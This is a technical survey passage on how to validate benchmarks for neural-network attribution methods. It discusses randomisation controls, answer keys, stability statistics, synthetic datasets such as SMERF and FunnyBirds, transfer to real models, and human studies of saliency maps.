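Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is also correct. Binder and colleagues kept the early layers of VGG16 and randomised the later ones. The early layers hardly responded to a lake surface or to grass, so these areas stayed unimportant whatever the later layers did. ResNet-34 has connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one of its layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a correct map should keep some of its structure.

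These objections matter less to a designer with an answer key, who can measure how well the new map scores instead of how much it changed. Noise then scores badly, as it should. If the key describes the model, the designer has to score the random network's maps against the trained network's key, because a method could score well against a key recomputed for the random network by describing that network correctly.

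### Testing against explicit alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a statistical answer to how low a control has to score. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately did not correct for the huge number of comparisons, a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

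The paper argues that explanations of neural networks are statistical estimates too, since researchers infer them from limited data under particular assumptions. They should therefore report the uncertainty and test each finding against explicit alternatives, such as the hypothesis that a network with random weights would have produced an equally good result. To do this, they repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks and calculate

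$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a method scores 0.62 on the trained network and at most 0.41 on each of 20 randomised networks. Then $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. If it had reached 0.62 on one of those 20, $p$ would be $2/21 \approx 0.095$, and the evidence would be weaker.

The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment far better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Chance was too weak a comparison, probably because the words reveal a lot about the sentiment even after random layers have processed them.

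A control should be a distribution of scores from many randomised networks, because a single network may score unusually high or low by chance. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.

The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all pass. In its example, two internal units, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly. They fail only under intervention. If a researcher switches A on while the input is "no", the output becomes "yes", but the explanation with only B predicts "no". Randomised networks can't expose this ambiguity. A designer can look for it by scoring rival answer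 keys and, if any tie, adding interventions that distinguish them.

### Breaking an attribution on purpose

The designer corrupts the answer key by known amounts to check that a score responds to the damage. For example, if three of ten features matter equally and the designer spreads a share $p$ of the attribution evenly over all ten, the mass share is $1 - 0.7p$. It falls steadily from 1.00 to 0.30 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. The top-3 share stays at 1.00 until $p$ reaches 1, because the three planted features still have the highest values. A benchmark that reports only the top-3 share would not detect even severe damage of this kind.

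In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations for tabular models and tested which of six scores detected the damage. Infidelity failed to detect it when they permuted an explanation. Complexity and sparseness even rated the damaged version better, because both measure only how concentrated an attribution is. They give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) the same score, and they improve under any damage that concentrates the attribution on fewer features.

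Selbæk and Hammer designed one of the six scores themselves. It rebuilds the model's predictions from an explanation and measures how accurate the rebuilt predictions are on new data. For SHAP and LIME, the rebuilding requires a smoothing step, which might have produced good results by itself. To check this, the researchers applied the same smoothing directly to the model's predictions, without any explanation, and it did worse than every explanation method. Benchmark designers can build a similar control for any processing they add, such as a blur.

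### Repeating the measurement

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods and an edge filter on all 10,000 test images. To see whether different images ranked the methods in the same order, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any of the scores was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge filter. Adding a control that nearly always came last had made the score look more consistent. Designers should therefore calculate alpha for the real methods alone.

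The average ranking also depended on how the researchers deleted pixels. When they deleted the most important pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest if they used random colours. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) did best, and gradient times input ranked last.

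A low alpha means that the average ranking poorly predicts which method will do best on the next image. The averages themselves can still be precise, and with 10,000 images their confidence intervals were very narrow. The study used only one network, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold if the network were retrained. A benchmark designer can test this by calculating alpha across retrained networks instead of across images, and again across slightly altered generators.

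### Combining stability and damage in one number

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool that measures whether a score stays stable under small disturbances and changes under large ones. It adds noise to the images in one test and to the network's weights in another. A disturbance counts as small if the predicted class stays the same and as large if it changes. The overall result is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1: how similar the scores remain after small disturbances, how much they differ after large ones, how often methods keep their rank, and how often a large disturbance makes the score worse.

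The table shows some of the results for ImageNet. The last column gives the fourth number in the two tests.

| Score | Overall result | Large disturbance makes the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping, a deletion score | 0.70 | 57%, 86% |
| Randomisation test | 0.70 | 72%, 54% |
| Mass share | 0.58 | 57%, 36% |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 20%, 3% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 47%, 55% |

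The pointing game checks only whether the pixel with the highest attribution is inside the object. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the pointing game and the mass share react weakly because objects in ImageNet fill so much of the picture. Both scores reacted more strongly on a dataset with smaller objects, so the designer of a synthetic benchmark can reduce this problem by planting small features.

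The overall result is hard to interpret, however. MetaQuantus measures similarity after small disturbances by averaging the p-values of a statistical test for a difference. When there is no real difference, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a score that handles noise perfectly should average about 0.5. An excellent score should therefore get an overall result of about 0.88, not 1. Most of the published average p-values are near 0.5. The highest, 0.87, belongs to the pointing game, which is so coarse that small disturbances often don't change it at all.

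### Covering the failures

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still miss a fault that none of its tasks trigger. A task can also make a sound method look faulty. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this happened to guided backpropagation in the randomisation test. Each image in MNIST contains only a handwritten digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A map for a network with random weights may highlight it too, so the similarity between the two maps isn't evidence against the method.

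Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. They added shapes to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. They also joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks. For the photograph pairs, the maps of untrained networks covered both objects. These results show that the original verdict depended on the choice of images, but they consist mostly of example maps, so they don't establish how often guided backpropagation highlights the relevant object.

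To check coverage, a designer can write one deliberately faulty method for each failure on the list. One might ignore signs, and another might highlight every object. If none of the tasks lowers a faulty method's score, the benchmark doesn't cover that failure. This check would have shown that BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles don't test how a method handles evidence against a prediction.

Which failures matter depends on what users need. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Suppose that a model computes

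$$f(x) = 0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3x_3,$$

all three features are 1, and an explanation may name only one. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves an output of 0.6, while keeping only $x_3$ leaves 0.3, so sufficiency favours $x_1$. Removing $x_1$ changes nothing, because $x_2$ takes its place, while removing $x_3$ lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.6, so comprehensiveness favours $x_3$. Both scores will give the same answer every time, so no test of reliability can settle which one to use.

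Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice needs to be justified by the setting. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the law and its purposes support some parts of it but do not settle others.

### When validation becomes circular

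A benchmark can't provide evidence for respected methods if researchers trust it because those methods do well on it. Suppose that five methods are equally good, and a designer keeps revising a benchmark until Integrated Gradients comes first. Each draft has a 20% chance of putting it first, but the published version is certain to. Readers learn nothing from the result, because Integrated Gradients would have come first whether or not it was the best method.

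Circularity is harder to spot when a score resembles an attribution method. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some scores are so similar to a method that they mainly measure this similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe an evaluation framework for tabular data that even assumes LIME's explanations are correct. MetaQuantus may have a milder form of the problem. The randomisation test did well in MetaQuantus, which also randomises weights, and Hedström and colleagues suggest that the test's built-in randomness may be the reason.

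Binder and colleagues first criticised the randomisation test for disagreeing with an occlusion test. LRP, which several of them had helped to develop, did well on the occlusion test. The disagreement can't show which test is wrong. Their argument about noise is stronger because it doesn't assume that any particular attribution method is good.

A designer can avoid circular reasoning by validating the benchmark with answer keys, controls and damaged attributions, none of which are compared in the final ranking. The designer can also use a real attribution method, but only where algebra proves it correct, as it does for gradient times input on the loan model with a zero reference. The method's good score in that case is not evidence that it is better than other methods.

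### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark uses pictures of five-part robots. The answer key lists the measured effect of removing each part, scaled so that the effects add up to 1. The background counts as a sixth region with a correct share of zero. The score, called similarity, is the sum across regions of the smaller of the attributed and correct shares. The designer sets the requirements in advance, then tests three attribution methods, A, B and C, on 20 retrained networks. Their average scores are 0.72, 0.70 and 0.51, respectively.

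| Check | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Scores 1.00, and no other division of credit does | 1.00, with no ties | Pass |
| Controls | All below 0.40 | Random values 0.24, edge filter 0.36, 20 randomised networks 0.22–0.35 | Pass |
| Damage: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the key replaced with random values | Steady fall | 1.00, 0.81, 0.62, 0.43, 0.24 | Pass |
| Stability | Each pair of methods keeps its order on at least 18 of 20 networks | A beats B on 12, and both beat C on all 20 | Fail |

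The designer can still conclude from the benchmark that C is worse than A and B on networks of this kind, but can't use it to choose between A and B. If the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.09 across networks, the standard error of the mean difference over 20 networks is 0.02, as large as the mean difference. Halving the standard error would take about 80 networks.

The designer should also test the same 20 networks on new images. If method A ranks first on the same 12 networks again, the ranking probably changes because the networks differ, and the designer can look for what those 12 have in common. If A ranks first on a different set of networks, the benchmark needs more images per network. In either case, a developer can use the benchmark to find faults in A on a single network, because the answer key for that network has passed its checks.

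Coverage has no row in the table because it limits what the designer can claim even when every other check succeeds. For instance, if no robot has two parts that can stand in for each other, the benchmark can't show how a method divides credit between such parts.

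## Do gains on synthetic tests carry over to real models?

A benchmark can pass every check on how it was built and still be a poor guide to how methods perform on the networks people use. Kim and colleagues, whose images of letters and boxes appeared earlier, suggest that a method's score on their benchmark is roughly an upper bound on its score in more complicated, real settings. If they are right, a developer can drop any method that fails on the toy images without testing it on real ones.

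### Seven rules and three backgrounds

The benchmark, SMERF, has rules that imitate the ways a network might recognise a baseball bat in a photograph. The network could rely on the bat itself, or only on the hitter and glove that usually appear with it. It could also rely on the glove when there is a hitter and on the bat otherwise. In SMERF's 64 × 64 pixel images, a letter stands for the bat, a small box for the hitter and a large box for the glove.

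| The label is 1 if | Lowest accuracy for any combination of objects | Overall accuracy on stadium photographs |
|---|---|---|
| there is a large box | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| the letter is B | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| both boxes are there | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| with a small box: there is a large box; without: the letter is B | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| with a large box: there is a small box; without: the letter is B | 0.91 | 0.99 |
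| with a small box: the letter is B; without: there is a large box | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| with a large box: the letter is B; without: there is a small box | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Kim and colleagues tested each network on 400 or 500 new images of every combination of objects. Many combinations differ in a single object, so a network that labels them all correctly must respond to the objects in the rule. This check is convincing for the first two rules. For the others, networks mislabelled up to 10% of the images in their worst combination, so the answer key for those rules is only approximately right.

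When the rule involved one object, most methods put more than half of their attribution on that object on average. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet. When the rule involved several objects, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached half, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. Only one version of LRP passed for every combination, and only on one rule. The researchers found the same decline in AlexNet and VGG16, two larger image networks, and in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks.

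The black background probably explains some of the good results on single objects. Unlike plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black reference give black pixels no attribution, so any attribution they misplace can only fall on the other objects.

Kim and colleagues trained new networks on each of two other backgrounds, random noise and photographs of baseball stadiums. Both backgrounds lowered the scores, and the stadiums lowered them more. On the stadium photographs, every method scored far below one half in its worst combination, even for the simple rules.

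The upper bound is based on these two changes of background. The letters, boxes and rules stayed the same, and the study didn't include an ordinary task such as recognising real bats. The stadium networks were also less reliable for two of the rules. A network can reach an overall accuracy of 0.93 across ten equally common combinations even if it is right only 30% of the time in one of them. Some of the drop may therefore come from networks that didn't follow the rule.

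A method designed for photographs could also break the bound. For example, a version of occlusion could fill each removed patch using a generative model trained on photographs. The model should produce plausible grass or stadium seats, but its output next to a white letter on black would be unpredictable. Such a method might do better on real images than on SMERF, and a developer who trusted the bound would have rejected it.

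### The same methods on cartoon birds and on photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), who designed FunnyBirds, provide the most direct evidence about transfer. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, they applied their removal approach to networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time and recorded the drop in the network's score for the correct class. A method's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution it assigns to each patch, averaged over the images.

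Each network was first trained further on images, half of which had one random patch missing, so that its training data included incomplete photographs. This hardly changed the networks, with ResNet-50's accuracy going from 76.1% to 76.9%. The method provides model ground truth for a full-size network on real photographs, but only at the level of patches, and it assumes that patches affect the output separately.

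Integrated Gradients with a reference of uniformly random values scored highest among the general-purpose methods, at 0.26, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.24. Both scores are low, but much higher ones are possible on this test. BagNet-33, a network designed to add up evidence from small patches, reached 0.80 with its built-in attributions.

Hesse and colleagues also reported FunnyBirds scores for 19 of the methods, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.67. Treating the 19 methods as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.87, but most are variants of a few basic methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

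Most of the agreement between FunnyBirds and ImageNet is about which methods are bad. The seven best methods on ImageNet were all among the top eight on FunnyBirds, but among those seven, the correlation between the two benchmarks was about −0.16. A developer could have used FunnyBirds to discard weak methods but not to choose between good ones.

The definition of importance seems to matter more than whether the images are real. The researchers also scored the methods on the same photographs with an ordinary deletion score, without the extra training. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.37 with the single-patch ranking, compared with 0.67 for cartoon birds. Integrated Gradients with the random reference fell from first place to fifteenth.

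These figures also show that synthetic scores aren't always upper bounds on scores for real images. On FunnyBirds' scale, 0.5 means no correlation, so Grad-CAM's 0.555 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.24 on ImageNet. After this conversion, 14 of the 19 methods did better on the photographs than on the cartoons. Ranking five bird parts is a different task from ranking 16 patches, so this doesn't refute the claim about SMERF. But a synthetic task that looks simpler to people isn't necessarily easier for attribution methods.

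### Which improvements survived

Developers mostly want to know whether a change that helps on a synthetic test also helps on a real one. The 19 methods include 13 pairs that differ in one setting, and each pair can stand for a change a developer might have tried.

| Change | Pairs | Same direction on FunnyBirds and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 5 | 4 |
| Add SmoothGrad | 5 | 3 |
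| Replace the black reference with random values | 3 | 1 |

Only eight of the 13 changes moved scores in the same direction on both tests, which is little better than chance. Integrated Gradients is the clearest failure, because a developer who tuned its reference on FunnyBirds would have chosen the worse one for ImageNet. A black reference scored higher than a random one on FunnyBirds (0.587 vs. 0.562) but lower on ImageNet (0.196 vs. 0.255).

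Larger changes carried over more often, however. All six changes that moved the FunnyBirds score by more than 0.04 went the same way on ImageNet. For instance, adding SmoothGrad lowered the score of Integrated Gradients by 0.108 on FunnyBirds and 0.147 on ImageNet. Only two of the seven smaller changes went the same way on both. The 0.04 cutoff was not fixed in advance, and the pairs share methods and images, so this pattern should be tested on other benchmarks before it is treated as a rule. It does fit the earlier advice to ignore small gains.

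The published FunnyBirds scores also have no uncertainty estimates. For ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues repeated the extra training with five random seeds and got almost identical rankings (correlations of at least 0.996). But all five networks started from the same trained weights, so the results don't show how much rankings would vary between networks trained from scratch.

### Making the synthetic data more like the real data

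If toy problems are a poor guide, designers can make them more realistic. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) did this for DNA in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, and their results changed the assessment of a published method.

Earlier simulations inserted short patterns, called motifs, at random places in random DNA. In real DNA, proteins that bind to these motifs often work together, and a motif may matter only near the centre of a region. The new procedure keeps this structure:

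1. Take stretches of 400 letters that are active in a given type of cell, and stretches that are active only in other types.
2. Use existing software to find motifs that are common in the active stretches, and record every place where they occur in both groups.
3. Shuffle the letters of an active stretch, keeping the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters. This destroys any pattern the software missed.
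4. Put the recorded motifs back at their original positions.

Both groups get shuffled backgrounds from active stretches, so a network can't tell them apart by their overall mix of letters. It has to rely on which motifs occur together and where. Prakash and colleagues made five such datasets, one per cell type, and tested 19 attribution algorithms on them.

One of these algorithms was a variant of Grad-CAM that Zheng and colleagues had published after it did well in a simple simulation, where the network only had to detect a single motif with a core of six letters. The method did poorly on the realistic data, especially with a network whose first layer reads eight letters at a time.

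Grad-CAM's formula explains this. For each channel $k$ of a layer, it averages the slope over all $L$ positions,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^k},$$

and uses that one weight everywhere. Suppose a channel detects a motif that raises the output in the centre of the sequence but has no effect at the edges. Grad-CAM gives both copies the same attribution. In the simple simulation this did no harm, because a filter of eight letters could recognise the whole motif and its meaning didn't depend on its position.

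The researchers tested this explanation by multiplying each neuron's activation by its own slope at the same layer, without averaging. Scores rose by very large margins on the network with short filters. On a second network, whose filters read 19 letters, scores rose greatly for three cell types, rose slightly for a fourth and fell slightly for the fifth. This fits the explanation, since longer filters can recognise more motifs without relying on their neighbours.

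The extra realism made the answer key less certain. The networks separated the two groups only moderately well (area under the ROC curve between 0.77 and 0.85), and they may have ignored some of the motifs labeled important in the key. Mutating each letter and measuring the change in output ranked second to DeepLIFT, but Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that this method's score may have been lowered where it correctly showed that a motif had no effect. Paired inputs would show which motifs the networks used.

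It is also unclear how much realism is enough. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) recommends comparing summary statistics of the simulated and real data. Prakash and colleagues checked that motifs occurred together and clustered near the centre, the properties that turned out to matter. Others still use simpler data. *BaGGLS*, a paper on a statistical method for finding interactions, for example, inserts a two-part motif with a fixed order and spacing into random sequences of 500 letters. This tests one kind of interaction well but would not show how a method handles the others.

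### Do results hold for larger models?

Most synthetic benchmarks use networks far smaller than the models people now rely on. SMERF's main networks have three or four convolutional layers. Hesse and colleagues compared networks of different sizes on ImageNet and found that attributions matched the measured effects less well as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers. For most methods, the match was also worse on a wider ResNet-50 than on the standard one. It was worse on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than on either ResNet-50 or the older VGG-16. The rankings of the methods stayed fairly stable.

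These results suggest that a good score on a small network overstates how well a method will do on a large one, though the ranking of methods is more likely to hold. But larger networks may also rely more on patches that can substitute for each other, and removing one patch at a time misses this. Some of the decline may therefore come from the ground truth rather than the attribution methods.

In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) tested attribution methods on text classifiers built on BERT and on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word after another. They added artificial words to real texts so that, for example, one word or an ordered pair of words determined the label. Then they checked that the trained classifier followed the shortcut and counted how often each method ranked the planted words at the top. Some of the most popular method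 configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts. The researchers recommend repeating the test for every new combination of task and model, which in effect advises against assuming that results carry over.

BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and it classifies text instead of generating it. Lee and colleagues' Llama model with the trigger word "Bumfuzzle" was closer to current use, but planting the answer firmly enough to test it damaged the model's other abilities. If planting an answer changes the model too much, the test is of little use for predicting whether gains will carry over to real models.

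Designers could avoid this by putting the answer in the prompt and leaving the weights alone. A prompt might list codes for 50 doors and ask for the code of the blue one. If changing the digits in that line changes the reply to match, and changing any other line has no effect, the line is part of the correct attribution, along with the word "blue" in the question. The same test works on a model of any size, and the designer can make it harder by having the model combine two lines or follow an exception. The test covers only looking things up in a text, so an attribution method's success on it would be weak evidence about how well the method explains something like a medical diagnosis.

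Attribution is also harder when replies are long. If a language model reasons before it answers, its final code depends partly on words it has just written. An attribution to the prompt alone then depends on whether the designer holds those words fixed or lets the model write them again after each change to the prompt. Designers of benchmarks for such models should state which option they chose.

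### Do the maps help people?

Even an attribution that describes a model correctly may not help the person who reads it, and few researchers appear to check whether it does. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found a human study in less than 1% of them.

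Two older studies compared automatic scores with what people could do. Both used now-outdated image classifiers, but using a newer model doesn't by itself make a heat map easier to interpret.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced faults into networks that tell birds from dogs. In one training set, all birds appeared against the sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background. They then used structural similarity to compare each method's attribution maps with a mask of the background. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, SmoothGrad 0.63 and plain gradients 0.62, while random maps scored close to zero.

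They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Map shown | Similarity to the planted background | Median rating, normal model | Median rating, model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.62 | 4 | 2 |
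| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 3 | 3 |

Integrated Gradients matched the planted answer best, but only its maps received the same median rating for both models. Three methods are too few to establish a pattern, and the similarity scores come from the bird and dog network, while people rated the breed classifiers. Still, these results don't suggest that a higher score made the maps more useful. People rejected networks with other faults, such as wrong training labels, much more firmly, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions.

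Participants could at least see the whole background highlighted, but in practice users don't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up, argues that attributions can confirm a shortcut someone already suspects but are poor at revealing an unexpected one. Benchmarks with a known answer test only the first, easier task, because the scoring program is given the planted feature's location.

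Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 people judge whether a classifier's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation. One group saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that most supports the predicted class. As a control, another group saw maps from a program that outlines the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table shows the participants' average accuracy over a mix of correctly labelled, mislabelled and manipulated images.

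| Shown with the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object (control) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neither Grad-CAM nor Extremal Perturbation was significantly better than the control. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, five people using Grad-CAM averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 77% for six who saw similar images.

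Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on images where the map overlapped more with a box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between people's performance and this overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU), was 0.22. For the other combinations of method and dataset, correlations with three localisation scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

These correlations understate the true relationship, because only about two people saw each image with a given map. If people's true accuracy averaged 0.8 across images with a standard deviation of 0.2, this noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.35, which is still weak, to 0.22. The study also used boxes around objects rather than a known answer, so it casts doubt on localisation scores more than on carefully checked synthetic ones. No comparable study has yet shown that the synthetic scores do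 better.

Automatic scores also disagree with one another, so they can't settle the question. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes tests in which a squared, smoothed version of Integrated Gradients beats the ordinary one on a network with a planted shortcut. Hesse and colleagues' single-patch test reverses that order (0.075 against 0.196), but their deletion score ranks the two methods as the 2023 paper does.

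### What evidence of transfer would look like

To test transfer, researchers would run the same methods, with the same fixed settings, on synthetic and real tasks and report how well the two rankings of methods agree. They would need to define importance the same way for both kinds of task, because a difference in definition could by itself make the rankings disagree, as the deletion scores on ImageNet showed.

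Researchers should report a confidence interval for the agreement between synthetic and real results, but comparing more methods is not enough to make it narrow. With a correlation of 0.67, they would need about 60 independent methods to put the lower end of the interval above 0.5, and there aren't that many. They can learn more by also varying the tasks and networks. Training ten synthetic networks and ten real ones from scratch would show how much the rankings change from one network to the next. To calculate the interval, researchers should resample the networks and whole families of methods, so that five variants of Integrated Gradients don't count as independent evidence.

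The correlation between synthetic and real rankings of attribution methods is hard to interpret without knowing how closely rankings from different real networks agree. Suppose the correlation is 0.60. If rankings from two real networks correlate at only 0.65, the synthetic test predicts a real network's ranking almost as well as another real network does. If they correlate at 0.95, the synthetic test is a much worse predictor than another real network.

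For developers, the most useful version of this study would test individual changes to methods instead of finished methods. Before running anything on real data, the researchers would list perhaps 30 changes, including some that failed on the synthetic test, and record each change's synthetic effect and standard error. Plotting the real effects against the synthetic ones would then show what fraction of a gain usually carries over, and how large a synthetic gain must be before developers can trust that the real effect will go in the same direction. The researchers could also test a few of the changes with users, who would look for faults they hadn't been told about. This trial should include a control group that sees maps made without the model, because in 2021 a map that only outlined the object did about as well as real attribution maps.
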